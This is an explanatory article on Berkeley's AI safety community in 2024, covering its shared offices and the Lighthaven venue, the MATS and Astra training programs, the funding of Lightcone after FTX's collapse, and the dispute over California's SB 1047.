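# The Berkeley AI safety scene in 2024

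## Which offices and programs made up AI safety in Berkeley in 2024?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of the technical work is on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2024, Berkeley, California, a university city across the bay from San Francisco, had one of the world's largest concentrations of AI safety groups.

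Many people in Berkeley's AI safety scene came from two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a website whose readers study how to reason well and worried about AI long before the public did. Effective altruists try to find the most useful ways to do good. Many of them settled on reducing the risks of AI, and they brought money and staff with them. The rationalists regularly meet technology figures at Lighthaven, a gated former hotel that covers much of a Berkeley block, according to The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025).

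The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit of LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, had its office in Berkeley, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, had an office downtown, which it told job applicants was thirteen seconds from the nearest station. OpenAI and Anthropic had their headquarters in San Francisco, a short train ride away.

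### The Lightcone Offices

At the start of 2023, Berkeley had two large shared offices for AI safety work. Redwood ran Constellation, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, ran the Lightcone Offices, which opened in August 2021 and closed for good on March 24, 2023.

Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, and his colleague Ben Pace explained why they closed the offices in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). They estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices, including guests and partygoers. Rent was $70,000 a month, about one and a half times what it needed to be, because Lightcone had started in a WeWork so it could open within three weeks, then spent about a year looking for a permanent site. Food and drink cost another $35,000 a month.

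Cost mattered less to Habryka, though, than his doubts about whether the office did good. He had justified it on the assumption that the people in and around it were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so that helping nearly all of them would do good, but he had stopped believing this. The November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, strengthened his existing doubts. He suspected that alignment researchers had made AI more attractive to investors by working on a technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He also thought that people from these circles had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If he was right, an office that made everyone in it more productive could leave the world worse off.

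Pace's complaints were more about the office itself. Running two sites split a small team, and few new projects had come out of the office except between people who already had a long history together. He had also been choosing members, including some whose work he did not admire, largely by their standing among effective altruists and their funders. Habryka regretted giving in to pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward.

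These are the views of two people, who wrote them quickly for an internal chat channel. Habryka acknowledged that some of his gloom might be ordinary discomfort at watching a social circle become professional. Pace interviewed 13 individual users and the heads of the resident organizations, and learned of benefits he hadn't known about. Still, the closure was a deliberate withdrawal by people who had built much of the local infrastructure, while interest in AI safety was rising.

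Three organizations had their main office there: the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the forecasting group AI Impacts and a startup called Encultured. FAR.AI opened its own coworking space, FAR.Labs, in downtown Berkeley that same month. By December 2023, FAR.Labs also housed AI Impacts and MATS, the training program described below, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). Lightcone had at first planned to move its whole office into the Rose Garden Inn, the hotel that became Lighthaven, but it dropped that plan and kept the hotel for other uses.

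### Constellation, FAR.Labs and Lighthaven

So Berkeley went into 2024 with three venues under three operators, and they did different jobs.

Constellation was the place for established organizations and long visits. Redwood created it as a shared office, and in its early days people from MIRI, the Alignment Research Center (ARC, which works on alignment theory) and Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, often worked there. By June 2023, people from roughly 20 organizations used it, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*. It later became an independent research center with Nate Thomas, a co-founder of Redwood, as chief executive. The center occupies five floors of a downtown office building, according to Constellation's job advertisement *Site Operations Lead*, though another version of the advertisement lists four.

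Constellation's staff saw hosting visitors as a large part of its purpose. In 2024, more than 100 researchers from around the world spent three months or longer there as Visiting Fellows. A May 2025 call for applicants offered travel, housing, meals and a desk for three to six months to people who had not yet spent much time in the office.

It is harder to establish exactly who worked at Constellation in 2024. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was hiring that summer for what its *Head of People* called a "beautiful coworking space in Berkeley", without naming the space. The best description of the tenants is *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, by a visitor who spent two weeks at ARC in December 2025. ARC, Redwood and Eleos AI, which works on the welfare of AI systems, were all at Constellation by then, and the visitor heard on a tour that fifteen to twenty safety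 organizations shared the office. Many were small and worked on a single problem.

Constellation has grown a good deal since 2024, judging by its own figures. Its job advertisement *Program Manager, Community* gives a figure of "over 100 people per week". The advertisement is undated but mentions the 2024 fellows, so it dates from late that year at the earliest. The figure is over 200 in Constellation's *Expression of Interest*, also undated, and over 300 in its *Astra Fellowship*, which is undated but quotes fellows from spring 2026. The first two figures count people the workspace hosts and the third counts "weekly visitors", so the tripling is only approximate. The number of resident organizations seems to have changed much less, from about 20 in 2023 to 15 or 20 in late 2025. If both counts are right, most of the growth came from larger teams and more visitors.

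FAR.Labs was smaller, with about 30 members in October 2023, when FAR AI's *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* invited applications from individuals and from one to three more organizations. It had about 40 members by December. FAR.AI ran the space at cost or a slight loss and wanted members' fees to cover it in full. During 2024 the space held a seminar every Wednesday, with speakers including safety researchers from the leading AI companies, and had more than 1,000 visitor-days, according to *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024).

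Lighthaven was for events and fellowships. A reader later asked why Lightcone was putting its effort into Lighthaven after regretting the Lightcone Offices. Lightcone replied that Lighthaven mainly hosted programs and charged for most things, which it thought made relations with users less "weird and sycophantic". Only 10 to 20 people, including the Lightcone team, had a permanent place at Lighthaven, while more than 100 had had near-permanent access to the old office.

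MATS took over the full campus in the winter of 2024 for both housing and office space. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that most of the trainees loved it, but some of the senior researchers who advised them did not. One had to hold meetings on a couch in a public area, and another got less done there than at Constellation because of interruptions.

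Two large offices became three venues rather than consolidating, and the people who had run one of the two decided to stop running offices for the field. The venues were not strong rivals, though. Over ten weeks that winter, the MATS trainees lived at Lighthaven, went to lunch at FAR.Labs and had dinner at Constellation. The main complaint about the FAR.Labs lunch was that there were more trainees than people the trainees had come to meet.

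### The Astra Fellowship and the Visiting Researcher Program

The word fits training better. Three programs opened in Berkeley on January 8, 2024, and between them they brought in roughly 100 people.

Constellation ran two of the three programs, with about 20 places each. The Visiting Researcher Program, which ran until March 1, let people with research already under way continue it from Constellation's office and meet collaborators. The Astra Fellowship, which ran until April 1, paired each fellow with an experienced adviser for a research project. Constellation covered housing and travel in both programs and paid Astra fellows a stipend of $30 an hour, a rate it adopted after MATS had.

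Astra has since become a larger commitment. The version that began in January 2026 lasted five months and paid $8,400 a month, and fellows who did experiments got about $15,000 a month for computing. By the autumn of 2026, Constellation staff were also supporting fellowship programs for Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How MATS worked

MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, is the larger operation. It began in late 2021 and had supported 213 trainees, whom it calls scholars, by the spring of 2024. Its staff estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers, and they worried openly that a single cohort of 60 could shift what the field works on.

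MATS selects its mentors first. Researchers send in an expression of interest in mentoring, and MATS leaders weigh how far their research might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts think of it, and what they would otherwise do with the time. Each mentor then gets a number of places and picks scholars to fill them, usually with a demanding test. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show their progress. Nanda then took 30 people through a month of remote training and kept ten.

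MATS had 429 applicants for its winter 2023–24 program and accepted 63 (15%). Individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. The retrospective lists 23 mentors by name, but its summary gives the number as 20. Funding limited the intake. Most mentors wanted more scholars than they got, and MATS could admit about 18 of the 63 only because the stipend had dropped from $40 an hour to $30.

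The main phase ran from January 8 to March 15, 2024. Mentors met their scholars at least once a week, and the median scholar got about two hours of a mentor's time. A research manager on the MATS staff held separate check-ins to ask what was blocking the work, and reported back to many of the mentors.

Halfway through the program, every scholar had to submit a research plan that named a way AI could cause harm, explained how the research would help prevent it, and set out the steps. Ten former scholars graded the plans, and the median mark was 76 out of 100. MATS had modeled the assignment on the application form of the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker to which many scholars would soon apply. The program ended with a two-day symposium of ten-minute talks, which researchers from around the Bay Area attended and graded.

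Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, featured in 52% of those talks and filled the entire first day. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations, featured in 37%. Rocket and colleagues thought there was too much interpretability and planned to cut back on the mechanistic branch in favor of more work on testing models for dangerous abilities and supervising models that people cannot fully trust.

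The summer 2024 MATS cohort met in Berkeley from June 17 to August 23. In the line-up MATS published that spring, interpretability still had seven mentors, the same number as oversight and control. Five mentors worked on evaluations and two on governance, which MATS had mostly not covered before. Applicants went through a general first stage and then chose which mentors' tests to take. After the winter program, 36 scholars continued their projects, over half of them in London and about four at FAR.Labs.

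### What became of the participants

Winter scholars rated their likelihood of recommending MATS at 9.2 out of 10 on average, and the median scholar gained five professional contacts. Mentors, who had chosen the scholars themselves, rated 56 of them. They predicted that 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year if they wanted to, 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a new research organization.

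Scholars reported that most obstacles to a career in the field shrank over the ten weeks, but that funding became a bigger one. Part of this increase may reflect the timing of the surveys, since scholars had just received a grant at the first and were about to lose it at the second. Rocket and colleagues also suspected that fewer mentors had hired their scholars immediately than in the previous summer. Skill at writing applications did not explain the increase, since 69% had felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal at the start and 82% felt confident at the end. The Long-Term Future Fund funded 30 of the 42 scholars who applied to it for money to continue. The most common obstacle at the end was a thin publication record, which over 60% named.

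In September 2024, MATS published an analysis of its alumni's longer-run results. It covers the first four programs, from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, so it excludes both 2024 cohorts. 72 alumni replied, or 46%. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable. About 68% had published alignment research during or since the program, most often as a LessWrong post.

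Seventy-two people replied to the survey, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. The share of all alumni still doing alignment work could be anywhere from about 36%, if all of the 85 or so who didn't reply had left the field, to about 90%, if all of them had stayed. People who are doing well in a field are probably more willing to answer a survey about it, so the 78% among respondents is more likely too high than too low.

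Even a perfect response rate wouldn't show how much of this was due to the program. Someone who beats six other applicants to a place, often after ten hours of unpaid test work, is already able and determined to get into the field. When MATS asked its winter scholars what they would otherwise have been doing, about 24% said alignment research alone and 13% said alignment research with a mentor, so more than a third expected to be in the field that winter anyway. Another 21% expected to be at a technology company outside alignment, and one scholar named the Astra Fellowship. In the alumni survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have existed without MATS, but "possibly" can mean a wide range of probabilities, and alumni can't observe what would have happened otherwise. Tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place would provide better evidence, especially since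 MATS staff describe them as generally quite talented.

By Constellation's count, over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at places such as Redwood, METR, Anthropic and the British government's AI institute. That is 16 or 17 of about 20 fellows, and Astra chose them partly because they seemed likely to end up in such jobs. Individual cases are more persuasive evidence of the program's effect. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, through Astra in 2024. The scenario they began there became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop, and they later co-founded the AI Futures Project.

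## Who paid for Berkeley AI safety, and how did Lighthaven become its event venue?

A few very rich people paid for much of the AI safety work in Berkeley, but mostly let others pick the grants. Open Philanthropy recommended grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, decided whether to fund them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which asks a changing group of people he respects to recommend grants once or twice a year. Until FTX collapsed, its Future Fund was another large source.

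Lightcone Infrastructure had relied on all three. In a November 2024 fundraising post, it asked the public for $3 million to get through the next twelve months. It had about $200,000 in the bank and had already cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million during 2023.

### Why Lightcone's funders left

FTX's bankruptcy estate sued Lightcone to get its grants back. Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, about half of what it had received, and spent another 15% on lawyers. That implies grants of roughly $3.4 million and legal fees of about $500,000, so Lightcone kept a little over a third of the money.

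Good Ventures stopped accepting Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund Lightcone. Habryka understood that Open Philanthropy was avoiding anything that might damage Moskovitz's reputation. Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money for groups that did almost any rationalist community building, even if that was a small part of their work.

SFF kept recommending grants to Lightcone, but Tallinn would withhold half of each future grant until the total withheld reached $1.29 million. This was in return for the $1.7 million that he and SFF's parent organization had put up for the FTX settlement. SFF therefore had to recommend about $2.58 million before Lightcone could receive a grant in full. About half of SFF's recommenders also had to sit out decisions on Lightcone because they were friends with its staff.

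Habryka estimated, in "extremely rough" terms, that Lightcone had lost two-thirds of its 2022 funders and that another sixth of the funding would go toward the settlement, leaving one-sixth. The estimate treats the three funders as equal in size.

This is Lightcone's own account, from a fundraising post, and Habryka's conclusion suited Lightcone. He wrote that none of its past funders had come to think less of its cost-effectiveness, so other donors should step in. Open Philanthropy's grant record only partly supports this. In 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million for Lightcone over two years, of which $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else. Open Philanthropy was therefore already withdrawing from Lightcone's other work while it still had Good Ventures' money to offer.

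Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, commented on the 2024 appeal, and Lightcone Infrastructure reprinted the comment a year later. Rose thought LessWrong and its sister site for alignment research had been strongly positive for the field, but had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects. Rose also wasn't sure whether Open Philanthropy would have renewed its support, because Good Ventures left before Open Philanthropy had decided.

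Rose's opinion of LessWrong rested partly on surveys of people whom Open Philanthropy thought were doing promising work. About 350 people answered the 2023 survey, which asked what had most influenced their careers. About 40 picked LessWrong (not counting Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing) and about 15 picked something else Lightcone had done. Rose pointed out that such a survey mostly reaches people who were helped. The 2023 survey was also too early to measure Lighthaven's influence. Habryka's claim about his past funders is well supported for LessWrong but much less so for Lighthaven.

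### Good Ventures stayed in Berkeley

The largest funder had stopped funding Lightcone, but it still funded AI safety work in Berkeley. In June 2024, Good Ventures gave MATS $3,382,029 for two rounds of its training program, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. That was more than Open Philanthropy had recommended for Lightcone over two years. One of the program's stated aims was to connect participants with Berkeley's AI safety researchers.

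MATS was also one of Lighthaven's main early customers. By the time Lightcone Infrastructure described the venue's first months of business, MATS had brought three cohorts there, with more than 100 scholars. So although Good Ventures wouldn't give to Lightcone, it was funding a program that had paid Lightcone rent.

### Who gave instead

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency founder, each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023. Their donations helped Lightcone get through the year after it lost an earlier source of cryptocurrency money. Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large rationalist following, gave $100,000.

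Raising money from a wider public was harder at first. On Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, Lightcone raised $82,005 toward a goal of $1 million. A campaign that began in November 2024 had raised over $2.1 million by January 19, 2025. A reader known as drethelin opened it with $150,000, and Lightcone named part of Lighthaven's gardens after him. Lightcone also offered a bench with a plaque for $1,000, then doubled the price when it began to run out of benches.

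Many of these donors already knew Lightcone's work but were giving it money for the first time. In the comments under the appeal, people announced gifts from about $10 to $25,000, and many said they were paying back years of reading LessWrong. One donor gave $500 but held back from giving more, believing that most of the money would go to Lighthaven. Habryka replied that, leaving aside a late interest payment, Lighthaven nearly paid for itself and most of the donations would support LessWrong and other projects. The donor then doubled the gift. Another reader wished Lightcone would split up so that people could support the venue without the website.

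Lightcone used about $3.1 million in donations in 2025. About $400,000 covered Lighthaven's losses for the year and $1 million paid interest owed since 2024, so the venue accounted for about 45% of the total. A member of Lightcone's staff had predicted slightly under half in the same comment thread.

Larger funders still helped in 2025. Lightcone made the late payment with money from SFF and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. A year earlier, Habryka had considered the Infrastructure Fund closed to Lightcone because he helped run a sister fund.

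### Buying the hotel

Lightcone bought the Rose Garden Inn for $16.5 million in early November 2022, about a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and spent about $6 million renovating it. Tallinn lent $20 million, enough for the purchase and $3.5 million of the renovation. Most of the rest came from SFF and Open Philanthropy. The interest on the loan is 5%, or $1 million a year.

FTX never gave money directly for Lighthaven, according to Habryka, but it had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. In its lawsuit, the FTX estate described closer involvement, with discussions throughout 2022 between FTX's foundation and Lightcone's parent organization at the time about buying the inn as a retreat center for effective altruists. Habryka thought Lighthaven had been worth its cost, but that nobody would have risked funding it if FTX had not been around.

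The campus has seven buildings and about 100 beds. At Lightcone's old offices, established researchers had felt swamped whenever a program brought in newcomers, so Lightcone valued having separate buildings. At Lighthaven, a fellowship could have its own building and still share a courtyard with everyone else. Habryka also filled the campus with nooks for two to six people. He thought that people at ordinary conferences stand in hallways in groups that grow to 20 or more, while a nook that seats eight keeps a conversation small.

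Habryka had expected Lighthaven to run at a loss, with donors covering about $1 million a year. That plan was reasonable in 2022 but no longer was by 2024, because two of Lightcone's three big funders were gone. Lightcone now needed the campus to cover its own costs, which meant filling it with other people's events.

### The accounts

Lighthaven took in about $1.1 million in its first nine months. It was in use about 45% of the time and covered about 70% of its costs. These are the forecasts and results for the next two years, from Lightcone's 2024 appeal and the one that followed in December 2025, *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*:

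| | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.0M | $1.8M | $2.6M | $3.2M |
| Upkeep and other running costs | $0.8M | $1.6M | $1.6M | $2.6M |
| Interest | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Shortfall | $0.8M | $0.8M | $0 | $0.4M |

In 2024, revenue and running costs were both $800,000 above forecast, so the shortfall was as large as Habryka had expected. Lightcone didn't have to cover all of it that year, because it had negotiated to delay November's interest payment until 2025.

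This delay accounts for about a third of the $3 million appeal. Lightcone budgeted $4.45 million for 2025, including $1.4 million for a core staff of six. It expected $2.55 million from Lighthaven, which left $1.9 million to raise, and the overdue interest brought that to $2.9 million. Lightcone had already cut salaries by half on average for six to eight months. Habryka had given up his whole salary and donated about $300,000.

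Revenue in 2025 was $600,000 above the forecast, but running costs seem to have risen by about $1 million. Habryka had expected them to stay flat because he saw waste he could cut and some one-time expenses that wouldn't recur. Part of the rise could come from a change in which costs Lightcone assigns to the venue.

Lighthaven therefore came much closer to breaking even than in 2024, but it still lost money, and Lightcone still depended on gifts. In December 2025 Lightcone warned that it would probably shut down and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. The counter on Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) showed $1,457,155 in June 2026, just above that amount, though it may not include gifts made by other routes.

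A sale might not have raised enough to repay Tallinn. Habryka estimated that the property was worth about $20 million, the size of the loan, if the buyer ran it as a conference venue. He guessed that a buyer who turned it back into an ordinary hotel would pay about $15 million.

### How Lighthaven set its prices

Lightcone priced each event individually for groups it already knew. It asked the organizer at what price they would prefer their next-best option, estimated what the event would cost Lighthaven, and charged the midpoint between the two.

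Suppose an organizer would pay at most $100,000 for a weekend that costs Lighthaven $50,000 to host. At a price of $75,000, the organizer pays $25,000 less than the weekend is worth to them, and Lighthaven earns $25,000 above its costs.

The weakness is that organizers report their own limit, and those who report it honestly pay more than those who understate it. If the organizer claims a limit of $80,000, the price falls to $65,000, so every dollar of understatement saves 50 cents. Lying is safe as long as the claimed figure stays above Lighthaven's costs, which the organizer may not know. Lightcone used the method with groups it already had relationships with, and most of them would want to come back, so they had some reason to be honest.

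Habryka also used the answers to argue that Lighthaven deserved donations. Organizers said, on average, that the venue was worth about twice what their event cost to host. The ratio is the same in the example, where an event worth $100,000 brings in $75,000, so each dollar of revenue represents $1.33 of value. Habryka expected revenue of about $2.8 million over the next year, so he put the venue's value to its clients at about $3.7 million. He reasoned that donors who thought the groups meeting there were worth funding should be willing to fund Lighthaven as long as it cost less than $3.7 million.

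Lighthaven passed this test in 2025, when $3.2 million of revenue would imply about $4.3 million of value against $3.6 million of costs. But the ratio comes from organizers' own estimates, and Habryka applied it to every event, including those that paid under other terms. If organizers understated the value, the true figure would be higher. However, organizers who thought the venue wasn't worth the money never booked it, so the average doesn't measure how much Berkeley as a whole wanted such a venue.

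### The events of 2024

After the winter MATS program ended in March, three gatherings did the most to make Lighthaven known as a conference venue. Each drew a quite different crowd.

LessOnline was Lightcone's own festival for bloggers and their readers, many of them rationalists who knew each other mainly from the internet. At the first one, in 2024, Lightcone made what it called basic mistakes and barely broke even. The 2025 festival drew over 600 people, made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000, and took about half as much of the core team's time.

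Manifest was a festival for people interested in prediction markets, where traders bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the prediction-market company Manifold, had the idea for it while wandering around Lighthaven during a meetup, and Habryka's team helped with the catering, security and equipment. Manifest was first held there in 2023 and again in 2024.

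The second Manifest started a public argument about its speakers. Some attendees objected that the organizers had invited several people known for their views on race and genetics. They said this had made parts of the weekend unpleasant and would keep other people away. Other attendees wrote that they had barely come across the subject and liked that the conference didn't exclude speakers for unpopular opinions. Both accounts could be accurate, because many sessions ran at once and visitors could attend different ones. Whether the invitations were a good idea depends on how much weight to give the people who stayed away. Lightcone rented out the venue and Chen's team chose the speakers, but a foundation worried about its reputation might not care much about the distinction.

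Chen's team also organized The Curve, which brought about 220 people to Lighthaven in November 2024, including some who feared an AI catastrophe and others who thought the fear was overblown. Bringing these rival camps together was not a goal of LessOnline or Manifest, and The Curve gave Lighthaven a use beyond serving people who already agreed with its owners.

Lighthaven didn't get everything. FAR.AI held its Bay Area Alignment Workshop for 160 people in Santa Cruz, down the coast, that October.

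Organizers who used Lighthaven seem to have been very happy with it. At conferences where Lightcone got a question about the venue onto the feedback form, the median rating was 10 out of 10 and the average was 9.4. The organizers of every annual conference held there wanted to return.

### Should Lighthaven rent to AI companies?

Lightcone needed paying customers, but it had to decide which ones to turn away. In *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, Mikhail Samin (2025) complained that Lighthaven had hosted an event where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke. He also reported that Habryka was willing to rent the campus to AI companies that wanted to recruit people to make AI more capable. Samin argued that donors had paid to keep the venue open because they thought it helped protect humanity, and that some now regretted it.

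Habryka confirmed that he would rent to the companies, but said that the price was crucial. He might charge three or four times the usual cost of such an event, perhaps enough to fund much of Lightcone's operations for months. He argued that if the price were high enough, a company would almost certainly lose more than it gained.

Readers voted Samin's post down to minus 60, though much of it concerned a private quarrel with Habryka over confidential information. Lightcone had also been open about taking outside customers. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* offered the space to "a wide variety of people/projects", with better prices for those Lightcone thought were good for the world.

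Habryka's argument about price is flawed, however, because a company that agrees to pay four times the usual rate presumably expects to gain more than that from the event. Lighthaven's own pricing method relies on customers knowing what a booking is worth to them. A sounder defense would be that Lightcone could do more good with the money than the company could do harm with its new recruits. That may be true, but it is harder for Habryka to argue than for most landlords, since he had closed the Lightcone Offices partly out of fear that he was helping people who made AI more dangerous.

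## How did the fight over California's SB 1047 divide Berkeley?

Senate Bill 1047, which the California legislature considered in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Well-known computer scientists at UC Berkeley took opposite sides on the bill, and even safety researchers who wanted it to pass disagreed about what it should contain.

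### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered fine-tuned versions of these models (versions trained further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. Nobody knew of a model that large in June 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for legislators.

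The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a version of it, protect the model from theft, and be able to shut down every copy under its control. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how good its protocol was, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, how faithfully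 the developer had followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. They would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and could not have punished employees who reported dangers. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

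The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. But it required only a plan for the cluster, and only if the legislature later funded the plan.

### A San Francisco bill with a Berkeley committee chair

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. The Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. The Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the changes 30–9 the next day, though some accounts give totals that differ by one vote. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

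The idea came from San Francisco more than Berkeley. Wiener said in Albergotti's *The brewing storm over California's AI bill* (2024) that the bill began as a grassroots effort with help from the city's "hacker houses", shared homes for young programmers. He had also attended a series of "A.I. salons" in the city. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had donated to Lightcone, wrote in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* that an ex-girlfriend of his had explained the risks of AI to Wiener at someone's request.

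Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop and promote it. They were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and the progressive group Economic Security California Action. Alexander credits the last group with the idea for CalCompute.

Berkeley's representative in the Assembly, Buffy Wicks, had more influence over whether the bill survived. She chaired the Appropriations Committee, which ruled on more than 310 Senate bills at a single hearing on August 15 and blocked about a third of them. LAist described such hearings as a notorious way to kill politically risky bills. The committee could have ended SB 1047 quietly, but it let the bill through with amendments.

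It is unclear how much Wicks personally shaped those amendments. Anthropic was behind many of them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*. The amendments removed the penalty of perjury for false statements and a planned state office for advanced models. They also replaced a requirement that developers provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care.

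### The split at UC Berkeley

Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI, signed a letter supporting the bill on August 7. His co-signers were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most influential AI researchers, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Under the bill, companies would assess their own risks and wouldn't need a license to train or release a model. Large developers had already promised to take many of the same precautions, but the four professors didn't think the public should rely on promises from companies with strong incentives to break them.

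Three of Russell's colleagues disagreed. Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia were the first three signers of *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter to Newsom. The letter had 228 signatures by mid-September 2024, although at least four people appear twice. Most signers worked in the technology industry. Besides those three, only one signer, a doctoral student, gave UC Berkeley as an affiliation. Researchers at the University of California wrote a separate letter opposing the bill. The letters show that prominent people at Berkeley took both sides, but they are poor evidence of how opinion divided across the campus.

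### Would the bill have harmed open models?

Academic researchers cared most about the disagreement over open models. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can run, study or modify the models. Gonzalez warned Newsom that the bill would kill the open development that AI research needs, "including work on AI safety".

The opponents' best argument was that interpretability research depends heavily on companies that publish weights. University labs can't spend $100 million to train a model, and they can't examine the inner workings of someone else's model without its weights.

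A company that releases a model's weights cannot take them back. The bill would have required the company to assess in advance how other people might modify the model, including by removing its safeguards. A cautious company might have decided to keep the weights of its next model private, and academics would then have had to work with older models.

Supporters replied that the thresholds protected researchers. Existing open models were too small for the bill to cover. A lab that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would not have taken on the developer's legal duties. The shutdown requirement, which opponents had feared would force every open model to have a kill switch, applied only to copies the developer still controlled.

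The thresholds address the worry that universities would face new legal duties, but not the worry about the supply of open models, because the companies that give away the most capable models are the ones most likely to spend over $100 million on training. Those companies could still have published the weights of a covered model if it posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the bill would have effectively banned the open release of a model with dangerous abilities. Gonzalez's prediction was therefore too strong, but the bill could have harmed academic research more as models became more capable.

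Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who also signed the veto letter, worried that the bill would make new approaches to safety legally risky. He argued that companies would copy one another's precautions because doing what everyone else did would be the safest defense in court. Under the bill, how a company compared with other developers was relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care, but a court could also have given it credit for a better protocol than its rivals had.

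### Supporters who wanted a different bill

In May, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, published a detailed assessment of the bill, *Thoughts on SB-1047* (2024). He said he was not speaking for his employer. He thought the bill was good overall if the state enforced it sensibly, but he objected to several provisions.

One disagreement was over the level of harm at which the bill should apply. Greenblatt thought regulation should focus on disasters that cause far more than $500 million in damage, and that restricting open models too early might do more harm than good. He suggested other tests, such as whether an AI could enable fewer than 20 moderately competent people to kill over a million, or could more than double the speed of AI research.

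Greenblatt also found a loophole. A company could take an existing model, train it for ten times as long, and call the result a "derivative" with no new obligations. He proposed that a model should stop counting as a derivative once someone had added more than 25% to its original computing power or cost. The June version of the bill set a limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, or 30% of the main threshold.

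Another June change made Greenblatt less confident in the bill. The Assembly's privacy committee removed the May version's "limited duty exemption" for developers who could show that their model lacked hazardous capabilities, for instance because it was weaker than a model that already had an exemption. Greenblatt had expected the first models above the computing threshold to qualify. In July he wrote that removing the exemption probably made compliance notably more expensive without making anyone safer. He still thought the bill would probably do more good than harm.

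Industry opponents had disliked the exemption for nearly the opposite reason. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* argued that it would make developers guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. Greenblatt saw the exemption as the main way to keep the bill from burdening harmless models.

Anthropic's requests for amendments caused a more bitter argument. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, accused the company of lobbying to "gut" the bill. He thought it made no sense to warn of a 10–25% chance of an extinction-level catastrophe and then argue that companies should be fined only after a catastrophe. Albergotti pointed out that Jaan Tallinn, whose loan paid for Lighthaven, had founded Tegmark's institute and provided Anthropic's initial funding.

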